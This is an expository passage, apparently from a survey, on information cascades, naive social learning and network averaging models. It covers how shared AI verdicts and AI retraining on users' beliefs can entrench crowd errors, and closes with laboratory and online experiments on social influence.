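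Very strong private evidence can also overturn a false consensus. Smith and Sørensen (1996), in *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, prove that a crowd can settle on a wrong answer if and only if there is a limit to how strong private evidence can be. In the worked case, no clock is better than 7 to 3, so one resident's clock can't outweigh two others. If there is always some chance that the next resident is an engineer with a log of the failure, someone will eventually dissent from a false consensus, and later residents will realise that only strong evidence could have made that person dissent. This may take a long time if such people are rare. Even when private evidence is limited, a high limit makes a false consensus unlikely. Eyster and Rabin show that if private evidence can make someone at most 95% sure, and there are two equally likely answers, a rational crowd settles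 on the wrong one at most about 5% of the time.

This reasoning assumes that everybody wants the same thing. Smith and Sørensen (2000) allow people's preferences to differ, and find that learning can stall without any consensus. Each group then stays split between two options forever, and nobody can work out from past choices which option suits them better. A reader of restaurant reviews would face this problem if they could not tell whether a diner left because the food was bad or because it was spicy.

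A small amount of new public information can break a cascade. Suppose the town has settled on no, and the power company issues a statement that points to yes and is as reliable as one kitchen clock. The statement cancels one of the two clocks on which the cascade rests. The next resident whose clock points to yes then has equal evidence on both sides and goes by that clock, so posts carry evidence again, even if thousands of people have joined the cascade in the meantime. In the version where undecided people toss coins, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a public report slightly weaker than one private observation is enough. They also calculate that, for a sequence of 1,000 people whose private evidence is right 75% of the time, the chance of ending up in the correct cascade is 81% without public reports, 86% with an average of one report and 98% with an average of ten.

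A possible real case of a cascade involved 84 maize growers in a New Mexico village. The share planting a new hybrid, which yielded three times as much as the old seed, rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers disliked the taste. This reversal fits the cascade model, but the same thing would be expected if each grower had tried the maize without copying anyone.

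Public information can do harm if it arrives before anyone has chosen. In Banerjee's restaurant example, the 51% estimate was weak public information, but without it the second diner would have been undecided and gone to B. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove more generally that an early public report can leave some people worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative.

The order in which people speak has a similar effect. Suppose the first resident's clock is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. The second resident should defer to the first, as should everyone after, so the whole town is right 71% of the time. If the first clock is right only 69% of the time, the second resident goes by their own clock, which gives later residents more evidence, and the crowd's accuracy rises to about 80%. Well-informed people therefore help most if they speak late. Bikhchandani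 and colleagues doubt that they would choose to do so, since the best-informed person has the least to gain from waiting.

Banerjee's remedy is to hide early choices. If 101 residents answered before seeing anyone else's post, and the town then published the tally, everyone after them could safely copy the majority.

### Followers who take every post as fresh evidence

Rational people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence. Eyster and Rabin show that when two answers are equally likely at the outset, such people become 99% sure of the wrong one at most 1 time in 99. The model can therefore explain crowds that are often wrong only if those crowds are also unsure.

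Eyster and Rabin assume that people treat each earlier choice as based only on the chooser's own evidence, forgetting that the chooser also saw the choices before it. A naive observer who sees a hundred diners choose restaurant A therefore infers a hundred pieces of evidence for it, when a rational observer would infer two.

The mistake misleads people even when everyone states their exact confidence. Suppose private evidence can be of any strength, but each of the first five residents happens to have evidence that would alone make someone 70% sure. The true answer is yes, the first two have evidence for no, and the next three have evidence for yes. The second resident correctly combines two pieces of evidence and reports being 84% sure of no. The third treats this report as independent of the first, and so counts the first resident's evidence twice. The fourth counts it four times and the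 fifth eight times. Three of the five pieces of evidence favour yes, but the fifth resident is 99.9% sure of no.

In general, the first person's evidence gets half of all the weight, the second person's a quarter, and so on. Eyster and Rabin simulated crowds whose private evidence varies in strength and points the right way 75% of the time. About 11% of the naive crowds became practically certain of the wrong answer. Only 0.2% of rational crowds were at least 95% sure of it by the tenth person, and rational crowds always learn the truth in the end. Naive crowds always end up certain, whether right or wrong, and Sánchez Peña (2026) closed a gap in the proof of this result.

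A naive crowd that stays moderately confident for a long time is probably wrong. If everyone has remained between 90% and 99% sure through a long series of reports, new evidence must have kept countering the effect of repeated opinions, which would otherwise have raised confidence sharply.

Reasoning correctly about copied reports sometimes means moving away from what people say. Suppose that one resident posts an opinion, two others each combine it with their own evidence, and a fourth reads all three posts. The fourth should add the evidence in the two later posts and subtract the first, because both of them already contain it. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) credit Eyster and Rabin with showing in 2014 that, in almost any setting, rational people should imitate only to a limited extent and should often do the reverse. They consider it unrealistic to expect people to discount the repetition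 fully when all their neighbours choose the same restaurant. Assuming that people don't discount it at all is also extreme, and Eyster and Rabin present that assumption as a simplification.

### Repeated averaging among neighbours

People also discuss a question repeatedly, and revise their views as they go. The standard model of this comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Everyone starts with a numerical estimate. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to, possibly including their own. If T is the table of weights, so that Tᵢⱼ is the weight person i gives to person j, and p(t) is the list of estimates after round t, then

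p(t + 1) = T p(t).

If everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly, and the estimates do not swing back and forth forever, they converge to a single consensus. This consensus is a weighted average of the original estimates. The weights, called influence, add up to 1 and satisfy

sᵢ = s₁T₁ᵢ + s₂T₂ᵢ + … + sₙTₙᵢ,

so a person is influential if influential people listen to them.

Suppose 1,000 residents each talk to the town's baker but not to each other. In each round, every resident averages their own estimate of the time with the baker's, and the baker averages everyone's, including the baker's own. At the start, the residents' clocks average 8:10 and the baker's clock reads 8:40. After one round, the baker has an almost perfect estimate of 8:10, but the residents' average has moved halfway towards the baker's original figure, to 8:25. In the next round, the baker also moves to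 about 8:25, because the residents' estimates now include the baker's original error. The town finally settles on 8:20.

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". Averaging is sensible in the first round, when every estimate is new, but people keep using the same weights when they hear the same information again. Their influence therefore depends on how well connected they are as well as how accurate they are. Some evidence that people make this mistake comes from experiments by Choi, Gale and Kariv, cited in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010). People in three-person networks had trouble judging repeated observations and indirect information of uncertain origin.

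When all links run both ways and people weight their contacts equally, influence is proportional to the number of contacts. If each person counts as one of their own contacts, the baker has 1,001 and each resident has two, so the baker's influence is 1,001/3,001, or about a third. If the original errors are independent and equally large, the effective number of votes is 1 divided by the sum of the squared influences, here about nine. If clocks are typically ten minutes off, the town's consensus is typically off by more than three minutes, compared with about twenty seconds for a plain average. An outsider who treated the thousand identical final posts as separate clock readings would expect an error of only about twenty seconds. Adding residents would not help, because the baker would keep about a third of the influence.

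Golub and Jackson prove that the consensus approaches the truth as the population grows if and only if the influence of the most influential person shrinks to zero. This is easiest to see when the original errors are independent, unbiased and equally variable, because the variance of the consensus is then the variance of one estimate multiplied by the sum of the squared influences. Since influences add up to 1, that sum lies between the square of the largest influence and the largest influence itself, so it approaches zero exactly when the largest influence does. Golub and Jackson's condition is much easier to satisfy than that of DeMarzo and colleagues, which requires the weights to balance exactly for a fixed group's consensus to make the best possible use of its information.

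The condition also rules out a small group with a lasting share of influence, because at least one of its members would then have a lasting share. A group can hold such a share even if everyone else gives it little attention. Suppose residents give 10% of their attention to five popular accounts, and the accounts give 10% of theirs to residents and the rest to each other. Influence settles when 10% of the accounts' share equals 10% of the residents' share, so the five accounts hold half the influence in a town of any size. If the accounts listened only to each other, they would end up with all of it. Acemoglu and colleagues cite related earlier work, which found that people who stay anchored to their initial beliefs can prevent a network from pooling its information properly.

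Passing Golub and Jackson's test may not be enough if most people start without an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to this case. Each original observation spreads through the part of the network closest to it, and its final weight depends on how many people are in that part and how well connected they are. If one resident's report reaches most of the uninformed town first, it gets most of the influence, even if no one has an unusual number of contacts. The consensus may then reflect only a fraction of the original observations.

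Quick agreement does not show that a crowd has pooled its evidence well. Golub and Jackson find that how fast people converge is unrelated to whether they converge on the truth. Once they have converged, their posts are all alike, and counting the posts cannot reveal whose evidence they came from.

The history of the discussion would be far more useful. An outsider who had the residents' estimates from before they talked to the baker could average them. In the naive crowd, an outsider who had every report in order and knew how people had combined them could subtract the repetitions and recover each person's evidence. Even a complete history of a cascade would not reveal the followers' evidence, because that evidence never influenced what they posted.

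## When the AI's summary goes back to the crowd: models of feedback

In the models so far, residents learned only from each other. Now suppose that an AI system also answers the question, and that everyone reads its answer before posting. Any error in that answer reaches the whole town. If the system later learns from the posts, those posts will include its own error, repeated by hundreds of people.

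### One AI verdict that everyone sees

Some social media platforms label news stories with an AI's verdict on whether they are likely to be true. Lu and colleagues add such a verdict to the cascade model. The platform produces one verdict per story and shows it to everybody. Users then judge the story one after another, and each can draw on a private impression, the AI's verdict and earlier users' judgements.

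In the town, the claim might be that the power failed before 8:30. Each kitchen clock again gives the right answer 70% of the time, and everyone knows that the AI is right 75% of the time. If the first resident's clock contradicts the AI, the odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the AI's answer based on its accuracy, but only 7 to 3 in favour of the clock's, so the resident sides with the AI and a cascade starts with the first post. This happens whenever people believe that the AI is at least as accurate as their own judgement, a threshold that Lu and colleagues call the Gateway. Above it, the crowd repeats the AI's verdict, right or wrong, and no private evidence enters the record.

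Suppose instead that the AI is right only 65% of the time. The first resident then goes by the clock. If the AI's verdict is correct, the clock agrees with it 70% of the time. The two together outweigh any single clock, so a correct cascade begins. The other 30% of the time, the evidence now leans slightly against the AI, and the next clock either tips it back or starts a wrong cascade. The chance x of ending in the correct cascade satisfies

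x = 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × x, so x = 0.7/0.79 ≈ 0.886.

If the AI's verdict is wrong, the crowd corrects it when one right clock directly follows another. A right clock followed by a wrong one takes the crowd back to where it started. The chance y of a correct outcome is therefore

y = 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × y), so y = 0.49/0.79 ≈ 0.620.

Neither figure depends on the AI's exact accuracy, as long as people think the AI is less accurate than their clocks. A crowd that defers to the AI is right exactly when the AI is right. A crowd that treats the AI as weak evidence has a 0.886 chance of being right when the AI is right and a 0.620 chance when the AI is wrong. Which crowd does better overall depends on how often the AI is right.

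| True accuracy of the AI | Crowd that defers at once | Crowd that treats the AI as weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 77% |
| 75% | 75% | 82% |
| 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% |

Deferring to the AI helps the town only if the AI is at least as reliable as two clocks that agree, which are right about 84.5% of the time. Between 70% and this break-even point, each resident does best by following the AI, but the town would do better if the early residents went by their clocks, which is Banerjee's herd externality again. A more accurate AI can therefore make the crowd less accurate. If the AI's accuracy rises from 69% to 71% and everyone knows it, the crowd's accuracy falls from 80% to 71%. If spreading the AI's error does three times as much harm as overturning a correct verdict, the break-even point rises to about 94%.

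People respond to how accurate they think the AI is, which may differ from how accurate it actually is. The first row of the table shows the harm from trusting a weak AI too much, and the last row shows the smaller harm from trusting a strong one too little. The threshold is less abrupt if the AI gives a confidence score instead of a yes-or-no verdict, because the crowd then defers at once only on stories where its score is high enough.

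### How people weighed the verdict in an experiment

Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an earlier experiment, in which people judged 40 news items in 480 sequences of eleven participants. A third of the sequences had no AI. In another third, participants saw the AI's verdict before forming an impression of the story, and in the rest they saw it afterwards. The AI was right 75% of the time, while participants' private impressions were right about 51.5% of the time.

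Participants who knew these figures and reasoned as the model assumes would always have followed the AI, but the first participant agreed with it in only about 65% of sequences. All eleven agreed with it in 4% of sequences when they saw the verdict first and 12% when they saw it later. Their choices suggest that the average participant gave the AI about half the weight of a private impression (0.49, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 0.67). The verdict still counted for about as much as three or four earlier participants' judgements, and for about six when it came first. The ideal figure was about 18, because the private impressions were so poor.

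A minority of participants deferred to the AI at once, which these averages don't show. About 20% fitted a pattern of giving the AI at least as much weight as their own impression. Another 46% clearly favoured their own impression, and the analysis could not classify the rest. Without an AI, no comparable group gave a single earlier participant that much weight.

The experiment is evidence that a shared AI error can mislead a crowd. When the AI was wrong, the majority was right in only 33% to 38% of sequences, compared with about 54% without an AI. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 71%. These figures imply that the majority was right about 62% of the time overall, well below the 75% that participants would have reached by copying the AI every time. Participants therefore trusted the AI too little. Under the model's formula, when private impressions are right 51.5% of the time,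 people do better by deferring to any AI that is right more than 53% of the time.

The data also cast doubt on the assumption that private impressions are independent. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% across stories, and about a third of the sequences turned against the AI whether it was right or not. Some stories probably gave most readers the same impression. This matters most if people and the AI tend to be wrong about the same stories. If private impressions were right only 40% of the time on the stories the AI gets wrong, the chance of correcting its error would fall from 62% to 21%.

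Lu and colleagues propose showing different users the verdicts of different AI systems, so that one system's mistake does not reach everyone. They simulated crowds in which 40% of people gave the AI too much weight and the others gave it too little. Using different AIs raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99% when each AI was right 85% of the time, and from 77% to 88% when each was right 60% of the time. But the simulated AIs erred independently, and real systems trained on much the same text may not.

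Another proposal is to call in an expert when a cascade is slow to form. People resist a wrong verdict more, so an average of 2.2 private impressions enter the record before a cascade starts, compared with 1.6 for a correct verdict. This warning sign disappears if enough people defer immediately. In the simulated crowd with the more accurate AI, only 13% of sequences were slow enough to trigger a review. Delaying the verdict doesn't solve the problem either. A strong AI that arrives late sways everyone who judges after it, while the overall tally can still show the earlier majority. Lu and colleagues therefore also recommend telling readers where the judgements came from, so they can distinguish independent evidence from repeated responses to one AI.

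### An AI that learns from the people it informs

The AI in that model never learns from the crowd. Acemoglu and colleagues study one that does, by adding it to DeGroot's model of repeated averaging. Everyone starts with one private estimate, and no further evidence arrives. In each round, the AI's answer a moves towards a weighted average of current beliefs, and each person i averages the beliefs of their contacts with the AI's answer:

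a(t + 1) = ρ a(t) + (1 − ρ) [α₁p₁(t) + … + αₙpₙ(t)]

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) [Tᵢ₁p₁(t) + … + Tᵢₙpₙ(t)] + βᵢ a(t).

The training weights α, which add up to 1, determine how much each person's beliefs count in the AI's training. Reliance, β, is the weight that a person gives to the AI's answer. The parameter ρ sets how quickly the AI updates, so it follows current beliefs closely when ρ is near 0 and changes slowly when ρ is near 1. The AI's first answer is a weighted average of the original estimates. Beliefs converge to a consensus, and the learning gap is the distance between this consensus and the unweighted average of the original estimates.

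Suppose a river divides the town, with four times as many people on the north bank as on the south, and that two people on the same bank are three times as likely to be in contact as two people on opposite banks. A northerner's contacts are then northerners and southerners in a ratio of 12 to 1, and a southerner's in a ratio of 4 to 3. The north's fair share of influence is its share of the population, 0.80. Without an AI, its actual share s satisfies

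s × 1/13 = (1 − s) × 4/7, so s = 52/59 ≈ 0.88.

Northerners mostly hear their own side's estimates repeated, so the south's evidence gets too little weight.

If everyone has a reliance of 0.3 on an AI with ρ = 0.5, the AI acts like an extra member of the network with a 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 share of influence. If the north has 95% of the training weight, its share of the final consensus rises to about 0.91, and the learning gap widens. If it has 80%, its share falls to about 0.84, and the gap roughly halves. Proportional weights don't fully close the gap, because after the first round the AI trains on beliefs that the north has already influenced too much. The north's share would reach 0.80 with a training weight of about 71%.

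Acemoglu and colleagues prove that an AI always makes learning worse if both groups rely on it equally and the majority's training weight exceeds r²/(r² + 1), where r is the majority's size divided by the minority's. For the town, this threshold is 16/17 (about 94%). Above it, the learning gap also grows as the groups become more separate. Giving the minority extra weight has less predictable effects. The next table shows the north's share of influence with a reliance of only 0.05 and the same updating speed. The learning gap is smaller when the share is closer to 80%.

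| How much likelier contact is within a bank | No AI | AI with 95% weight on the north | AI with 80% | AI with 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 81% | 82% | 81% | 77% |
| 3 times | 88% | 89% | 87% | 83% |
| 10 times | 92% | 93% | 90% | 83% |
| 100 times | 94% | 95% | 86% | 63% |

The last column follows a general pattern that they prove for low reliance. Favouring the minority overcorrects when the groups mix freely and helps when they are moderately separated. When the groups hardly talk to each other, it overcorrects again, because little besides the AI connects them and the AI's tilt towards the minority builds up over many rounds.

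### Why a slower AI is safer in this model

The designers of an AI may not know how separate the groups are or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any choice of training weights improves learning across a range of networks, at every level of reliance in each group. They find that a range of weights improves learning in all these cases if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but essentially no choice of weights does if it updates faster.

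An extreme case shows how an AI that updates quickly can make learning worse. Suppose contact is eighty times as likely within a bank as across the river, and the AI follows current beliefs as closely as possible. If only southerners use it, it improves on having no AI only when the north gets less than about 9% of the training weight. With more, the AI overwrites the south's original estimates before they can cross the river. If only northerners use it, and rely on it almost completely, it helps only when the north gets more than about 95%. In this case the AI brings southern beliefs north in every round while almost nothing travels back, so southern beliefs eventually dominate even if the south's weight is modest. No single weight improves learning in both situations. If the AI instead moves only 0.1% of the way towards current beliefs in each round, a weight of 80% improves learning in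 both.

Slow updating works because the AI's first answer contains only original evidence, and a slow AI keeps repeating that answer while beliefs settle around it. In the earlier case with 80% weight and a reliance of 0.3, the north's share of influence is about 85% with the fastest updating, 82% if the AI moves a tenth of the way each round, and just over 80% if it moves a hundredth.

The test is demanding, however. For groups of this relative size, the proof covers ranges of separation that begin above 8 and extend beyond 80, although this condition is sufficient and may not be necessary. If designers knew that contact was exactly three times as likely within a bank, any weight between about 65% and 77% would improve learning at every level of reliance, even with the fastest updating. The theorem therefore shows that fast updating can leave designers with no safe choice when they know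 little about the network, not that it harms every crowd.

### Several local AIs or one for everyone

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single global AI with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose the power failed at different times on the two banks, and only the people living on each bank saw when theirs failed. Northerners should then have all the influence on the first question, and southerners all the influence on the second. Without an AI, northerners have 88% of the influence on the first question and southerners have 12% on the second. A local AI for each bank trains only on the people who live there. If people's reliance is 0.3 on their own bank's AI and 0.1 on the other bank's, and ρ is 0.5, northerners' influence on the first question rises to 93% and southerners' influence on the second rises to 38%.

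A global AI uses the same training weights for both questions, so the two informed groups' shares of influence always add up to 100%. With 80% weight on the north and a reliance of 0.3, the shares are 84% and 16%. Shifting weight to the south would improve the second answer but worsen the first. The general theorems show that local AIs are better than no AI on both topics, and that a global AI does worse than the local ones on at least one.

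Much of this advantage comes from knowing in advance who has first-hand evidence. The model also starts uninformed people with a belief of zero, which enters the averages as though it were evidence. A global AI that could tell eyewitnesses from everyone else could use different weights for different questions.

### Whether errors grow or die out

The consensus in this model is always a weighted average of the original estimates, so it can never lie outside their range. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, ask when errors can instead keep growing. They track only the size of the distortion in people's beliefs and in the AI's output. In each round, people pass distortions on to each other, which multiplies them by an amplification factor g, for example because a platform promotes popular posts. People get a share u of their information from the AI, regulators or developers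 filter out a share k of its distortion, and checking removes a share d of what arrives. The AI then retrains on a mixture of old data and society's current beliefs. Distortions die out if

(1 − d) × [(1 − u)g + u(1 − k)] < 1,

and grow if this product is above 1. The speed of retraining affects how quickly they grow or shrink, but not which of the two happens.

Under the formula, if distortions would die out in the network without an AI, so that (1 − d)g is below 1, they also die out with one, even if nobody filters its output. This runs against the paper's emphasis on AI as a source of instability. Bos and Bosi state that wider AI use calls for stronger filtering in this region, but their formula requires none anywhere in it. Where the network is unstable by itself, more AI use can help, because the network amplifies what people tell each other but not what they hear directly from the AI.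 Suppose g is 1.2 and checking removes 10%. The product is 1.08 without an AI, 1.044 if people get 20% of their information from an unfiltered AI, and 0.99 if they get 50%.

In this version, the AI also adds no errors of its own after the start. Bos and Bosi separately consider an AI with a constant error, which leaves society with a lasting level of distortion even when the network is stable. With g = 1.2, 25% removed by checking and half of all information coming from an unfiltered AI, that level is about 68% of the AI's own distortion. A stable network therefore prevents runaway growth but doesn't guarantee accuracy. The equations are approximations for beliefs close to the truth, so they can be used to show that small errors start to grow, but not how large those errors become.

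Model collapse is a related process that can occur without anyone believing the AI. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) describes how models trained on earlier models' outputs lose diversity and accuracy as the rarest human content disappears. Suppose each new model learns from 1,000 posts that the previous model wrote. If an engineer's log of the power failure appears in one post in a thousand, there is a 37% chance that it is missing from the next sample, and no later model can recover it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) likens this narrowing to what happens when a model repeatedly trains on its own answers, although that training can improve the model at first.

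Acemoglu and colleagues compare their result to model collapse, but the remedies differ. Developers can limit collapse by keeping AI-written text out of the training data, and in Baumann and Akçay's model, its severity depends on how much of that text gets in. Filtering out AI-written text would not stop the feedback loop in the town, because residents write every post themselves after reading the AI's answer.

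### If new evidence keeps arriving

The advice to update slowly holds only if the truth is fixed and all the evidence is available at the start. If a repair crew revises its forecast of when the power will return, an AI that closes 1% of the remaining gap each round needs 69 rounds to cover half of the change, even if all the residents adjust at once. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) simulates people in a changing environment who either learn for themselves or copy an AI. The AI returns the previous round's average belief, which is out of date whenever the environment has just changed. Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that copying, even when it is easier than learning alone, can leave a population no better adapted than if everybody had learned alone. According to *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, this paradox disappears when people who copied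 an AI unsuccessfully can go back and learn for themselves.

A crowd can settle on a false belief even when its members keep gathering new evidence. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models a crowd in which everyone makes a new measurement each round and reports their belief and confidence to an AI, which combines the reports and broadcasts the result. Each person then treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier reports. If there are M people, the AI multiplies their confidence by λ₁, and they multiply the AI's by λ₂, then old evidence comes back with Mλ₁λ₂ times its previous weight. When this product is above 1, the weight of old evidence outgrows that of new evidence, and beliefs settle permanently on a false value. Otherwise they reach the truth. With 100 people, values of λ₁ and λ₂ just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, although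 Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight in larger groups.

A false value can still be close to the truth. If a thousand residents' clocks have independent errors, the average of their first reports is already close to the right time, so the locked-in belief would be nearly right but far too confident. The danger is much greater if the early reports share an error, because later evidence could not correct it.

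This result depends on people adding up confidence they should discount. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules* (2026) proves that dispersed private evidence eventually leads everyone to the truth under a wide range of averaging rules, as long as nobody stops listening to others too quickly or gets stuck at an extreme opinion. In the model of Lu and colleagues, by contrast, every user brings new evidence, but above the Gateway it has no effect because it never appears in the record.

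There is some evidence that a loop of this kind already operates. Qiu and colleagues found sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of ideas in people's messages to chatbots after OpenAI released new GPT versions. But they also found increases in some cases, and a new release can change who uses a chatbot and what they use it for, so the drops may have other causes.

### If people keep their own evidence, or share an error

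In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people's original estimates affect later beliefs only through what they and others currently believe. This is why everyone ends in a single consensus, and why early distortions last. Suppose instead that residents never stop consulting their own clocks. Each always posts a time that is 20% their clock's reading and 80% the AI's answer, and the AI averages the posts equally. If the clocks average c, the AI's answer x can settle only where

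x = 0.2c + 0.8x, so x = c.

Even if the AI starts at 8:40, its answer returns to the average of the clocks. The residents still disagree, but their posts are only a fifth as spread out as their clocks. If the training weights are unequal, the answer settles at the average of the clocks weighted the same way. The weights therefore matter even more than before, and the updating speed no longer affects the final answer.

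The learning gap also measures how well a crowd pools its estimates, which is the same as accuracy only if their errors are independent. Suppose the power failed at 8:10. The northern clocks average 8:10, but the southern ones average 8:30 because their owners all set them by the town hall clock, which runs fast. The plain average is 8:14. With the reliance and updating speed of the first case, the AI that puts 80% weight on the north leads the town to about 8:13, and the one that puts 95% leads it to about 8:12. The second AI produces the more accurate answer even though its learning gap is larger. The results about fair weights don't apply to crowds in which one group shares an error.

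Finally, the AI in these models of repeated learning only averages. A language model may drop a minority view or count copies as separate reports, and the theorems do not cover either failure. A language model could also do better than averaging. If a system used only each resident's first post, as written before it published any answer, its own output could not enter its evidence, however often it updated. It would still repeat any error that those posts shared.

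## Experiments with human crowds: influence, double counting and ways to correct for them

The models do not settle how much weight people give to each other's answers or whether people notice when several answers come from one source, but experiments can measure both.

### Guessing in turn

In 1997 the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt turned the cascade model into a laboratory game. A die roll selected one of two urns, and students had to guess which. One urn held two balls marked a and one marked b, and the other held two marked b and one marked a. Six students took turns to draw a ball, look at it privately, put it back and announce a guess, which earned them money if it was right. A draw points to the right urn two thirds of the time, so two matching guesses outweigh the next student's draw. In the main version, a cascade was possible in 56 rounds and formed in 41 of them. If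 students reason correctly, and go by their own draw when the evidence is balanced, the share of cascades that settle on the wrong urn is

(1/3)² / [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 1/5.

Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and then changed what students were paid for. When students were paid if the group's majority was right, they more often announced their own draw, which gave later students more evidence. When they were paid for agreeing with the others, substantial cascades formed.

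A cascade has little time to break in only six turns. Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences in 2007 and found that cascades kept collapsing and re-forming, because some people went by their own draw when they should have followed the others. When a cascade re-formed in the opposite direction, the switch was more often than not from the wrong answer to the right one. Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010. When people would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned only 53% of the available payoff, little more than random guessing would have earned them. Participants in the news experiment of Lu and colleagues made a similar mistake when they gave an AI's verdict half the weight of their own impression. This kind of mistake costs the individual money, but it also lets others keep learning from that person's private evidence.

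### Download counts and first votes

It is usually impossible to tell whether an item became popular because of its quality or an early accident, because we see only one outcome. Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), got around this by having eight separate groups choose from the same songs. Their website offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of them recruited through a website for teenagers. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were split among the eight groups, called "worlds", and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

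Downloads were more concentrated on a few hits in all eight worlds than among participants who saw no download counts. The worlds also disagreed about which songs were the hits. The best songs, judged by their popularity without counts, rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Both the concentration and the disagreement grew in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. Someone who saw only one world would find a clear consensus and could easily mistake it for a judgment of the songs' quality. Salganik and colleagues note that when people know more about others' choices, they seem to agree more, but what they will agree on becomes harder to predict.

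In *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 people, Salganik and Watts reversed the songs' true popularity ranking and showed the false counts to new participants. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs recovered in the long run despite the false counts.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, found the same kind of effect on a working website where users vote comments on news stories up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News. The researchers gave randomly chosen comments a single false upvote or downvote as soon as they appeared. The false upvote raised the chance of a further positive rating by 32% and the final score by 25% on average. Users corrected the false downvotes, so the crowd's average score would be too high even if false votes of both kinds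 were equally common. Muchnik and colleagues attribute the herding partly to changed opinions and partly to turnout, since manipulated comments also drew more votes. The effect varied by topic and by whether the earlier votes came from friends or enemies.

### Seeing other people's estimates

Songs and comments have no correct score, so experiments with them cannot show whether influence moves a crowd away from the truth. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich questions with known answers, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006 (198). The students, in groups of twelve, answered each of six questions five times and earned money for coming close. Between rounds, depending on the question, they saw nothing, the group's average, or everyone's estimates.

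When the students saw others' estimates, their own estimates became much less spread out, but the error of the group's collective estimate did not fall significantly. The truth ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an observer counting outward from the middle had to include about one more estimate on each side to enclose it. The students also became more confident.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues use shows who gains and who loses:

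average squared error of individuals = squared error of the average + spread (variance).

Suppose the power failed at 8:10 and three residents put it at 8:12, 8:30 and 8:36. Their average is 8:26, which is 16 minutes late. The individuals' average squared error is 360 square minutes, of which 256 comes from the error of the average and 104 from the spread. If the three talk until they all say 8:26, the spread disappears and the individuals' average squared error falls to 256. The residents are now more accurate on average, but the crowd's answer is still 16 minutes late. An outsider is worse off, because the disagreement that would have been a reason for caution is gone. In 2011, Farrell reanalysed the Zurich data and confirmed that the individual students did become more accurate.

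The data also contain a shared error unrelated to influence. Many students got the order of magnitude wrong, and a few gave enormous answers. The plain average of the first estimates was therefore too high on all six questions, by 59% to 1,357%. It was closer to the truth than an individual student's estimate only 21% of the time. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so limits the effect of huge guesses, was closer than an individual estimate 77% of the time. But it was too low on every question, by 12% to 55%. Adding more students of the same kind would not have corrected this tendency to guess low.

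### Who revises, and who is central

Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, reports an experiment with Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, first published in 2017, in which influence improved the crowd's answer. The 1,360 participants, recruited online, estimated quantities such as the calories in a plate of food or the number of candies in a jar. In 13 networks of 40 people, everyone had the same number of contacts. In each of another 13, one person chosen at random had far more contacts than anyone else. People in the networks answered once alone and then twice more, each time after seeing the average answer of their contacts. A control group of 320 answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

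| Change from first to third answer | Equal contacts | One central person, pulling towards the truth | One central person, pulling away from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | −43% | +19% |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | −48% | +32% |

In the networks with equal contacts, individual error also fell by 23%, compared with 3% in the control group. The networks with a central person showed no reliable gain overall, because the result depended on that person's first guess. Participants knew nothing about the shape of their network, so the central person had no special authority and influenced others only because their guess entered more averages.

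DeGroot's model explains the gain in the networks without a centre. When everyone has the same number of contacts and moves equally far towards them, the group's mean stays the same. If the accurate people move less than the others, the mean moves towards the truth. Suppose the resident who said 8:12 moves only a tenth of the way towards the average of the other two, while they each move halfway towards the average of their own contacts. The new estimates are about 8:14, 8:27 and 8:28:30, and the mean moves from 8:26 to 8:23. If the accurate resident instead moves halfway and the others a tenth, the mean moves to 8:29.

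In the experiment, people with larger first errors tended to revise more, even after Becker allowed for the fact that their contacts' average was usually further from their own estimate (the remaining correlation was 0.25). Groups where this tendency was stronger also improved more in networks without a central person, but the tendency made no detectable difference in networks with one. The theoretical study *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) similarly concludes that influence helps when accurate people are harder to sway and better connected.

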